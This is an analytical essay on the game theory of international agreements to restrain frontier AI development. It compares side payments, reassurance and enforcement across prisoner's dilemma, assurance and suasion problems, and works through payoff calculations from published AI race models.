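# Side payments or assurance: what inducement a state needs to forgo frontier AI

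## Two cooperation problems and the remedies proposed for them

One state can use side payments or reassurance to get another to accept limits on its behavior. Side payments are money, goods, access or concessions that a state receives in return for restraint. Reassurance includes acts and institutions that make a state more confident that the other side will also show restraint. A third tool, enforcement, means detecting a breach and punishing it with retaliation, sanctions or the withdrawal of benefits. Verification, or checking whether a state complies, supports both reassurance and enforcement. International relations scholars have debated which tool suits which kind of conflict since the late 1970s, mostly with regard to arms, trade and money.

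Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the programmes that build them) raises the same question in a practical form. A government that asks another to hold back its programme needs to know whether it must pay that government, threaten it, or merely convince it that its rivals are holding back too. A wrong choice can waste the whole effort. Inspections will not persuade a government that wants to win the race whatever others do, and money may not persuade one that would gladly stop but suspects a rival of running a secret programme.

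### Four payoffs and two games

The usual analysis simplifies the situation to two states with two choices each. A state can restrain (hold back frontier development as agreed) or race (continue at full speed). A state's payoff is R when both restrain, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it restrains alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers T to R, R to P, and P to S. The table below ranks each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's rank first. The ranks come from Aggarwal and Dupont's textbook chapter on these games, *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*.

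| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This outcome is the prisoner's dilemma's only Nash equilibrium, because neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone. Trust would help little here, because A would still do better by racing even if it were certain that B would restrain.

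In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, the top two payoffs switch places, so the order is R > T ≥ P > S.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best reply is now to do whatever B does. That gives two equilibria, one in which both states show restraint and one in which both race. Both states prefer the first, but the second is also stable because if only one state stops racing, its payoff drops from 2 to 1.

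The argument depends mostly on two differences between payoffs. Temptation is T minus R, what a state gains by racing while the other restrains. Exposure is P minus S, what a state loses by restraining while the other races. Temptation is positive in the prisoner's dilemma and zero or negative in the assurance game. Exposure is positive in both, so a state that expects its rival to race will race in either game. Observers therefore cannot tell which game two states are in just from seeing them race.

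The ranks in the table also don't show how much worse one outcome is than another. Aggarwal and Dupont consider the bad equilibrium of the assurance game "rather unlikely", given how attractive joint restraint is to everyone. That may hold for hunters, who lose only a dinner if they cooperate alone. If restraining alone means permanent subjection to a rival, a state would want to be far surer of the other side before it stopped, even though the ranks are the same.

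### Jervis on the fear of restraining alone

The modern argument starts with *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis took the stag hunt from Rousseau. The hunters will all eat well if they stay at their posts, but the stag escapes if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the shared stag to any other outcome. A hunter may still leave because he suspects that another does not understand the situation, cannot control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or distrusts a third. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, since it gives the others a reason to doubt him.

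The prisoner's dilemma adds an offensive motive to this defensive one. A state may defect (the literature's word for what is here called racing) to exploit a rival as well as to guard against it. Jervis then asked what would make joint cooperation more likely in either game. He named three kinds of change:

- raising the gains from joint cooperation, or lowering the cost of cooperating alone;
- lowering the gains from exploiting the other, or raising the cost of mutual defection;
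- raising each side's expectation that the other will cooperate.

In this notation, a side payment for joint restraint raises R, a penalty for breach lowers T, and reassurance changes what each state expects the other to do without changing the payoffs. The later dispute over remedies is largely about which of these to try first.

Jervis himself put the most weight on exposure. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state with a margin of safety can wait to see what the other does before choosing. In Jervis's account, the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was about exposure. Opponents believed that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two camps could have disagreed about the programme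 even if they had agreed entirely about Soviet intentions.

One of Jervis's examples shows that money can provide reassurance. A proposal in the 1970s would have guaranteed white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. Jervis argued that the guarantee would make them more likely to stay, even though it seems to encourage leaving. He assumed that each was willing to stay if most others did, but that in a mass exodus nobody wanted to be among the last, who would get less for their property and have more trouble finding a country to take them. The guarantee raised the payoff of the last to leave and so weakened the reason to leave early. Jervis called this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but by the definitions above it is an assurance game, since each person's first choice was to stay provided the rest stayed. The guarantee works as insurance rather than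 as payment for consent, and the guarantor may never have to pay it out.

Jervis also gives a cautionary example of how governments fill in such tables. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He considered three cases. If Britain built alone, it gained a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built alone, it gained an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and Britain had spent a lot of money to be no better off. Nicholson concluded in favour of building. He left out the case in which neither built, an omission that Jervis said strongly biased the analysis. In the notation used here, Nicholson had included T, S and P but not R, so he could not compare R with T, the one comparison that separates the two games.

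### From two games to four problems

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, used the games to build a theory of international regimes, by which he meant arrangements under which states decide jointly because deciding separately would leave them worse off. He distinguished two problems that lead states to form regimes. In a dilemma of common interests, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the main case, states want an outcome that their separate choices will not produce. The solution, which Stein called collaboration, requires ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance. In a dilemma of common aversions, states want above all to avoid a clash but disagree about the best way to avoid it. The solution is coordination, which enforces itself because a state that departs from the common rule immediately hurts itself.

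The assurance game fits neither category well, and Stein discussed it mainly in his notes. He thought that states in this game would reach the good equilibrium if each knew the other's preferences. If they did not, an arrangement might arise solely to provide that information. He called such arrangements "assurance regimes" and gave extradition treaties as an example.

Another of his notes applies to rivals with different preferences. Suppose that A has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the assurance game. A races whatever B does. B can work this out, so it races too. Each ends with its second-worst outcome, although joint restraint would have given A its second-best and B its best. An agreement has to treat the two differently because A must give up its freedom of choice, while B needs to know that A has done so and will continue to do so. Paying B for restraint that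 it already prefers would not meet these needs, and neither would a treaty that imposed identical duties on both for the sake of even-handedness.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised the tendency to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of international cooperation, and showed that coordination problems have very different properties. His criticism still applies to much casual talk about arms races. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that the question of cooperation arises only if states prefer joint cooperation to joint defection and would also rather defect alone than cooperate alone. If a state prefers joint defection to joint cooperation, the situation is what Oye called deadlock, and conflict follows because there is no common interest. He cited the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an analyst who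 observes conflict should "think Deadlock" before asking why a shared interest went unrealised.

Oye's conclusion about deadlock depends on the payoffs staying fixed, and side payments can change them. If one state would lose a little from an agreement and the other would gain a lot, the gainer can compensate the loser and create a common interest. If both would rather race than stop, neither has a gain from which to pay the other. Oye's own scheme allowed for the first case, since he described issue linkage, the tying of one matter to another, as a way for two states to alter their payoffs by combining dissimilar games.

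Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, combined these ideas to answer a narrower question than the ones later readers have applied her work to. She asked when states should choose multilateral arrangements, which have general rules that apply to all members. She argued that the answer depends on the type of cooperation problem, and that such arrangements can be feasible and efficient for coordination problems but are not for collaboration problems. The table lists her four types of problem, with the remedies given for each in her paper and the works it builds on.

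| Problem | What the states want | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Each does best by breaking the deal while the other keeps it (prisoner's dilemma) | Monitoring, and a credible threat of retaliation |
| Coordination | All want a common rule but differ over which | Bargaining over the rule, which then enforces itself |
| Suasion | One wants the agreement enough to comply in any case; the other does better by not complying | Issue linkage: a promise or a threat on another matter |
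| Assurance | Each prefers to comply if the other does | Information about the other's preferences and conduct |

Her example of suasion was the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, which the United States and its allies ran through a committee called CoCom. As Aggarwal and Dupont retell it, the United States wanted to control exports whatever its allies did. European governments knew this, and they could profit from sales without upsetting the overall balance between the blocs. An American threat to abandon the embargo would therefore have had little effect, and the United States had to persuade the Europeans to participate fully.

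Oye had earlier explained the same committee differently. He thought the members shared an interest in the embargo, and that CoCom helped because its list of banned goods settled what counted as a breach. On Martin's reading, the allies instead needed an inducement. Both accounts probably describe part of what happened, which suggests that assigning a real dispute to one of the two problems takes considerable judgement.

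### Where side payments belong

In the typology, the remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is enforcement. Martin points to the result that cooperation can last in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if states value the future highly and their threats to retaliate are credible, and Stein calls for monitoring and compliance mechanisms. Side payments fit best in suasion games, as the friendly form of issue linkage. People often reduce this literature to the rule that prisoner's dilemmas need side payments and assurance games need reassurance. The part about assurance games is close to what Stein and Martin wrote, but the part about prisoner's dilemmas is a looser version of the original claim. Oye's essay, the fullest treatment of changing payoffs among these texts, does not use the term "side payments".

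Arithmetic supports the original placing. If the numbers in the first table are amounts instead of ranks, each state needs more than 4 from joint restraint to prefer it to racing alone, so the two together need more than 8. Joint restraint yields 3 each, or 6 in total. A payment from one rival to the other when both restrain only redistributes that 6, so it cannot remove the temptation to race for both states. The two could instead promise to compensate each other for a breach, but a government that has just broken its promise to restrain is unlikely to honour a promise to pay, so this promise would also need enforcing.

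A payment from a third party, or a large gain on another issue, changes the payoffs. Suppose a third party gives each state 1.5 whenever both restrain. R rises to 4.5, which exceeds T, while P and S stay at 2 and 1. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, a change that Jervis also described, though not with payments in mind. Each state still has to believe that the other will restrain. If the third party instead pays each state the same amount for its own restraint, whatever the other does, S also rises, to 2.5. Restraint is then the better choice in every case, so neither state needs assurance about the other.

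The rule of thumb is therefore partly right. A payment can reduce the temptation to defect, so a designer who has found a prisoner's dilemma has reason to consider one. But payment is not the standard remedy, and it does not make enforcement unnecessary.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, raised a deeper objection: classifying some issues as "coordination" and others as "collaboration" misdescribes what leaders face. He argued that there are always many possible ways to arrange an arms or trade treaty, and states have to agree on one before they can enforce it. Nearly every issue therefore involves first a bargaining problem, which resembles a coordination game, and then an enforcement problem, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

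Fearon's claim that bargaining comes before enforcement seems right, and it corrects the habit of treating frontier AI itself as one game or another. R is the payoff from a particular agreement. A limit that freezes a rival's lead and a limit that lets the other side catch up first give the same two governments different values of R, so one draft may leave a state in a prisoner's dilemma where another would put it in an assurance game. Fearon's argument also implies a second use for side payments, which can settle who gets how much from a deal that all sides already prefer to having none. His enforcement stage is harder to accept as a general description. If every party to the chosen draft prefers R to T, the payoff from defecting while the others comply, then after bargaining the parties still need assurance, and penalties for breach matter mostly because they reassure the others.

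### Mutual restraint and one-sided forgoing

Both tables at the start describe mutual restraint, in which all parties hold back. A leader, the state ahead in frontier AI, might often ask a follower behind it to forgo frontier AI instead, which means giving up its programme while another state keeps one. The two requests can sound alike because the follower stops in both cases.

Mutual restraint and forgoing are different problems for the follower. Under mutual restraint, a follower that trusts the leader compares R with T. Under forgoing, the leader continues openly and by agreement, so the follower compares S with P, and P is higher in both games. Even a follower with the most cooperative assurance preferences will therefore refuse unless the offer raises S, through a payment, a share in the results or a guarantee of protection, or a threat lowers P. Verifying the leader's programme cannot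 help, because the follower already knows that the leader is racing.

Forgoing frontier AI looks most like a suasion problem, since one state wants the agreement and the other does better without complying. But the likeness is incomplete, because in the CoCom case the United States controlled its own exports while pressing the Europeans to do the same, and could at least say that it asked for nothing it did not do itself. A leader that asks another state to forgo frontier AI while continuing to develop it cannot say this.

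The follower still needs reassurance, but now about what the leader will do with its advantage and whether the payments will continue once the follower has dismissed its engineers, rather than about whether the leader will restrain its programme. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro make a related argument about threats in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. To coerce a state, a challenger must credibly threaten to punish defiance and credibly assure the state that compliance will meet with restraint. A follower gains little by giving in if it expects new demands afterwards. Jervis had noted the underlying problem in 1978, which is that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors.

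Some proposals combine the two requests. A leader may ask the follower to stop now and promise to stop later itself, once it has reached some level of capability or safety. Until then, the follower is forgoing frontier AI alone and bears the risks of doing so. The arrangement becomes mutual restraint only if the leader does stop, and by the time the leader is due to stop, the follower may have lost the means to object if the leader continues.

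## How to tell which problem a state faces

To tell the two problems apart, the designer should first ask whether the state would race if it were sure that the other would not. If it would, its temptation is positive, and confidence that its rival will hold back will not stop it. If it would not, the designer should also ask whether it would race if it were sure that the other would. A state that would race only in that second case has the preferences of the assurance game, and one that would hold back in both cases needs no inducement.

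Conduct alone rarely shows which problem a state faces, so whoever designs the inducement has to reason from what makes winning attractive and racing dangerous. Recent models of an AI race differ considerably, but most use the same few quantities: how much better it is to win than to lose, how much of the benefit reaches the loser anyway, which state is ahead and by how far, and how likely and how harmful a loss of control would be. Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does.

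### First-mover gains and shared risk

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduced the choice to a single inequality. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose, once and without knowing each other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to managing risk. Restraint in this model therefore means slower development, not a halt. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, receiving a payoff A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also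 lowers both countries' payoffs by c, whichever develops AGI first, to account for loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

When both keep to the baseline, a country expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it alone accelerates, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference is its temptation:

temptation = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is less than c, they are in the assurance game defined above, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone is worth 2 before counting the risk, so a c of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a c of 3 gives an assurance game. If more of the benefit spills over to the loser, so that B is 6, that value falls to 1.

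Exposure, by contrast, equals (0.5 − x)(A − B). The term c drops out because a rival that accelerates has already put both countries in danger, and restraint would not reduce that danger. In this model, a country therefore responds to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, however great the danger. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, which the paper lists among the assumptions that later work could change.

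The study assigns no values to A, B, x or c, so its title names only one of two possible results. It concludes that Washington and Beijing are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the gains from being first exceed the risks, and that cooperation becomes possible if both come to judge the reverse. The two countries in the model are also identical, including in how they see the risks, which limits the model's use for preparing an offer to a particular government.

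In a second version, the countries earn some return from ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

temptation × (1 − p)/p < the interim return from joint restraint − the interim return from accelerating alone

where p is the chance that a round passes without AGI. With a temptation of 1 and a p of 0.9, joint restraint has to earn only 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. With a p of 0.5, it has to earn 1 more. A government that thinks AGI is close is therefore harder to satisfy. It is not obvious why a slower programme would earn more in the meantime, though fewer accidents might be one reason. If the countries can also respond to each other's past conduct, a threat to accelerate permanently after any breach can help to sustain restraint.

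Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Repeated play can help in the other RAND study, so the two disagree on its effect, and a designer should not count on it to overcome the temptation to defect. Both studies find that a large enough shared danger can overcome that temptation.

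### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if artificial superintelligence (ASI) is as great a prize as advocates of racing to build it claim, the danger must be large. ASI means AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, the paper grants the advocates' assumptions that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

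If ASI would cost a nuclear power its deterrent, a state that nears ASI gives its rivals a reason to attack. They might strike its data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. The racing state could avoid a serious risk of attack only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win themselves. In the last case, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the research has more reason to strike.

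The racing state also runs a greater risk of losing control of its AI. A system that could overpower every army could overpower the state that built it, and a decisive advantage implies that capabilities have jumped too fast for safety research to keep up. Finally, the few people in charge of the system would hold a decisive advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states face a trust dilemma, which they illustrate with payoffs of 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S.

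The numbers are illustrative, but the dangers affect the comparison between R and T that the test requires. A state that races alone still faces a frightened rival and may not be able to control the system it builds. The domestic danger, concentration of power, is the least dependable of the three, because a ruler who expects to command the system may see it as a reason to build.

The assumption that a state cares only about survival also matters. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that its ASI would escape control and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it were sure that China would not build, it would hold back, since building would add a risk of ruin without making it any safer. A state that also wanted wealth or dominance might still build.

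In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) move from one game to the other in four steps. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their size.

| What they take into account | R | T | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The dangers of a joint race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
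| Doubts that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No temptation, but no preference for restraint |
| The benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The second row halves exposure, so a state loses less if it restrains itself and its rival does not. It does not change the result of the test, which compares T with R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arguably understate their case by counting the dangers only against a joint race. Several of those dangers, including misaligned AI and preventive war, would also threaten a state that raced alone.

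Doubts that frontier AI would bring dominance reduce a state's temptation to build it. Progress may be gradual enough that a state gains a decisive advantage only if it is far ahead, and rivals can prevent such a lead by stealing a model, training their own on its outputs or sabotaging the project. Military strength may also continue to depend on producing weapons in large numbers, which better software does not quickly change.

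The last row is the weakest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R because cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks, but somebody still has to bring both about. The final payoffs describe the game states would play once such arrangements worked, so they are poor evidence that a given state already prefers restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make two concessions that fit an assurance game. They take no position on whether a state should race if its opponent is certain to, and they accept that a race may be hard to avoid without cooperation.

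Those who see a prisoner's dilemma have a good reply to both papers. Many of the dangers come from haste, and a state whose rival has really stopped does not need to hurry. It could develop frontier AI more carefully than any state in a race, so it may be most tempted to do so when its rival holds back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies may change if speed and risk are not linked.

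The best counterargument is that nobody can choose A − B and c separately. Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent, though they name a link between them as a possible extension. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the two rise together, and a government cannot consistently expect AI to defeat every army on earth but do only modest harm if it escapes control. This argument seems strong against a state that hopes for total dominance. It is weaker against one that expects large commercial or military gains short of dominance, since those may come from systems it is confident it can control.

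### A contest between unequal states

The payoff tables above treat both states alike, but a leader and a follower may have different reasons to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, models two states with different chances of winning. Each state either races towards ASI or pauses to make it as safe as possible.

The model begins with a contest function, a formula that turns a lead in capability into a chance of winning. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

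w = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/σ))

and the follower wins otherwise. States with equal capabilities have an even chance. The authors describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how ASI can be built. One of the states always wins in their formulas, however, so σ really measures how loosely a lead is tied to victory.

A state that wins keeps control of its system with probability s if it raced, and with certainty if it paused. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, which implies a 15% chance of catastrophe for a state that races and wins. This figure is partly a judgement, because the surveys of AI researchers they draw on do not yield it directly. Racing is faster because it involves cutting corners, so racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^b, where b is (1 − s)/σ.

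A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At a W of 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything. Spill-overs to the loser reduce W. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost C, which may be greater than 1. A state's expected payoff is therefore

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

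where s is its own level of safety and s′ is its rival's.

Each state has two thresholds, found by setting its payoff from pausing equal to its payoff from racing. In both formulas, w is the state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

- It pauses against a pausing rival if C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × (1 − w) − 1.
- It pauses against a racing rival if C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × (1 − w) − 1.

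Temptation disappears at the first threshold, and exposure disappears at the second. Both thresholds fall as w rises, so the leader gives up racing at a lower C than the follower.

Roussel and colleagues sort the combinations into four "worlds". In Preemption, only joint racing is stable. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma and cases in which only the follower is tempted to race and the leader races in response. In Trust, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, only joint pausing is stable.

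The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues produces only two games because it counts the full harm as soon as either country accelerates. In the newer model, a state that pauses while its rival races may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. Restraint can therefore be worthwhile even against a racing rival if C, the harm from catastrophe, is high enough.

### The running example

In a case that Roussel and colleagues call "informed enemies", W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If the leader has a lead of 0.1 and both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 0.73 and the follower with probability 0.27. These probabilities are new calculations from their formulas and do not appear in their paper.

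Here b is 1.5, so a state that races alone multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. The follower's chance rises from 0.27 to 0.62, and the leader's from 0.73 to 0.92. The follower gains more because it starts further from certain victory. Its payoff is 0.27 from joint restraint and 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing alone. These are equal when C is 2.79. The leader's two payoffs are equal when C is 0.39.

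| C | Leader | Follower | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Tempted to race | Tempted to race | Both race (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 0.39 to 2.79 | Restrains if the follower does | Tempted to race | Both race |
| 2.79 to 4.31 | Restrains if the follower does | Restrains if the leader does | Both restrain or both race (assurance game) |
| Above 4.31 | Restrains in any case | Restrains if the leader does | Both restrain |

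When C is between 0.39 and 2.79, the states are the mixed pair that Stein described. At a C of 1, for example, the leader gets 0.73 from joint restraint and 0.65 from racing alone, while the follower gets 0.27 from joint restraint and 0.44 from racing alone. Only the follower is tempted to race alone, so an offer has to overcome the follower's temptation.

When C is above 4.31, no remedy is needed, provided the follower knows how the leader sees the danger. But while C is below 13.42, the follower would still race if it expected the leader to race, so a follower that misjudged the leader could start a race that neither wanted.

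Analysts can use this scale to ask officials about C. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C is the drop in value from losing the race safely to losing control of AI, divided by the drop from winning the race to losing it safely. A follower with a C of 2.79 thinks the first drop is nearly three times as bad as the second. A government that considers defeat by its rival almost as bad as human extinction has a C close to 0, however seriously it speaks about the risks of AI.

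Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost is rising. They cite expert statements, the founding of AI safety institutes and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows growing concern. But C is a ratio, and none of these indicators measures what governments would give up to avoid losing to a rival. Much of the evidence is also American, so we can infer little from it about a follower elsewhere.

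The thresholds move a long way when the other quantities change. Each row below changes one value in the running example.

| Change | Leader tempted if C is below | Follower tempted if C is below | Leader restrains in any case if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7 | Never tempted | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| 5% chance of catastrophe | 1.12 | 4.75 | 2.31 |
| σ of 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.39 |
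| No lead | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Lead of 0.2 | Never tempted | 3.56 | 1.35 |

More spill-over to the loser reduces temptation for both states, while a lower chance of catastrophe increases it. The lead affects whether there is an assurance game, which requires C to be above the follower's figure and below the one in the last column. For equal states, this range runs from 1.59 to 8.86. It disappears at a lead of about 0.13, when the leader's chance of winning reaches 0.79. At a lead of 0.2, if C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader restrains and the follower races to overtake it. If the model is roughly right, reassurance helps mainly close competitors, and a follower well behind is more likely to need payment or a threat.

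Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a related result with a model in which the players can change speed at any time. They have two profit-seeking firms in mind, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as the more advanced firm moves further beyond it. Of their two equilibria, only racing is possible when the risk is low, only restraint when it is high, and both in between. Faster progress in safety and greater patience favour restraint, while a firm that can hide new capabilities for a time is more tempted to abandon restraint.

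Even in the equilibrium with restraint, the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model races until it has caught up, while the leader may wait for it. In the model, only the most advanced system creates risk, so the follower adds none by catching up. A follower that sees risk this way may readily accept a limit at the frontier but refuse one that keeps it behind the leader.

### What the state is being asked to accept

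The result of the test also depends on what follows restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is temporary, and one of the states still wins afterwards. The follower's payoff from joint restraint is only 0.27 because a pause makes the contest safe but leaves the follower no less likely to lose.

Katzke and Futerman have in mind an agreement under which nobody builds ASI. The state in their example considers subjection to a rival as bad as losing control, so its C is 0. In the running example, that value would put both states in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet the same state would willingly join a lasting halt if it were sure its rival would comply, because the halt would protect it from both dangers. A follower might therefore reject a two-year pause that preserved the leader's advantage but accept an open-ended ban, even though the ban restricts it more. A designer's question should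 therefore specify how long the limits last and who is likely to be ahead when they end.

If the leader asks the follower to forgo frontier AI, the follower's exposure to the leader's race determines which problem it faces. The model's figure for this case, 13.42, is already high, and it is based on a pausing follower that keeps about an 8% chance of beating a racing leader, whereas a follower that has dismantled its programme has none. The leader's race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe whether or not the follower takes part. By forgoing frontier AI, the follower would give up a 23% chance of winning safely without making itself any safer, so fear of losing control, however great, would not persuade it to accept.

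## How large a payment must be, and when payment cannot work

A payment for restraint must make up the difference between what a state gets by restraining and what it could get by racing. That difference, and therefore the payment, depends on what the other state does. The table shows the payoffs in the running example when C, the cost of losing control of AI, is 2. Winning the race safely is worth 1 and losing it safely is worth 0. These and all later figures for the running example are new calculations from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

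| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| It races alone (T) | 0.508 | 0.342 |
| Both race (P) | 0.321 | −0.071 |
| It restrains alone (S) | 0.191 | −0.201 |
| Temptation (T − R) | −0.223 | 0.073 |
| Exposure (P − S) | 0.131 | 0.130 |

At this value of C, the leader prefers joint restraint to racing alone, so only the follower needs an inducement to keep an agreement that the leader is keeping.

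### What an outside payer must cover

Suppose a third party offers a state an amount m for restraining, whatever its rival does. If the state expects the rival to restrain, it compares R + m with T, so m must be at least T − R, its temptation. If it expects the rival to race, it compares S + m with P, so m must be at least P − S, its exposure. The payer must offer at least the larger of these amounts to make restraint the best choice in both cases. A state that is unsure what its rival will do needs an average of the two amounts, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is.

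The follower in the table would therefore accept a payment of 0.073 if it were certain the leader would not race, about 0.10 if it thought the odds were even, and 0.130 if it expected the leader to race. Distrust of the leader thus nearly doubles the payment the follower needs. The leader needs nothing if it is certain the follower will not race, but 0.131 if it expects the follower to race.

The payer can spend less by making the amount depend on what both states do. It could promise the follower 0.073 if both restrain, and promise either state 0.131 if it restrains while the other races. Restraint would then be each state's best choice whatever the other does (strictly, the payer should add a little to each amount to break ties). If both restrained, the payer would owe only 0.073. The promise of 0.131 is insurance, like the guarantee to white Rhodesians in Jervis's example. It works only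 if the states believe that the payer could and would compensate the loser of a race to superintelligence, which is a demanding commitment for any guarantor.

All these amounts are fractions of the difference in value between winning safely and losing safely. If a government valued that difference at $10 trillion, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, 0.073 would be about $730 billion. Nobody knows the real value, and two ministries in the same government might disagree about it by a factor of ten, so the model is more useful for comparing offers than for setting a budget.

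### Payments between the rivals themselves

Few outsiders could afford such sums, so the payer is more likely to be the rival. Suppose state A pays state B an amount m, but only while both restrain. A will keep to the deal if R_A − m is at least T_A, and B will keep to it if R_B + m is at least T_B. The payment must therefore satisfy

T_B − R_B ≤ m ≤ R_A − T_A

and such an m exists only if

R_A + R_B ≥ T_A + T_B

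The joint-surplus condition requires that the two states together get at least as much from joint restraint as the sum of what each could get by racing alone, even though they cannot both race alone at the same time. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from racing alone (T) is greater than the payoff from joint restraint (R) for both states, so the condition always fails and payments of this kind cannot solve the problem.

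At a C of 2, the leader's and follower's payoffs add up to 1 from joint restraint and 0.851 from racing alone. The follower needs a payment of at least 0.073 to prefer restraint, and the leader can give up to 0.223 before it would rather race. The next table gives the results for other values of C, assuming both governments have the same C.

| C | Follower needs at least | Leader can give at most | Result |
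|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.015 | Payment fails |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.084 | Payment fails |
| 1.36 | 0.133 | 0.134 | Payment just works |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.223 | Payment works |
| 2.5 | 0.027 | 0.292 | Payment works |
| 2.79 | 0 | 0.332 | No payment needed |

As C rises, racing becomes less attractive to both states, so the follower asks for less and the leader can afford more. When C is below 0.39, the leader is also tempted to race and has nothing to offer. From 0.39 to 1.36, the leader would like to pay the follower not to race, but the follower asks for more than the leader can pay without becoming tempted itself. Payment between the two states works only from 1.36 to 2.79, a little over half of the range in which the follower alone is tempted.

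A larger lead widens the range of C over which a payment helps. Payments never help when the states are equal, but at a lead of 0.2 they help when C is between 0.72 and 3.56. This is mostly because a leader that is further ahead has more to protect and gains less from speed.

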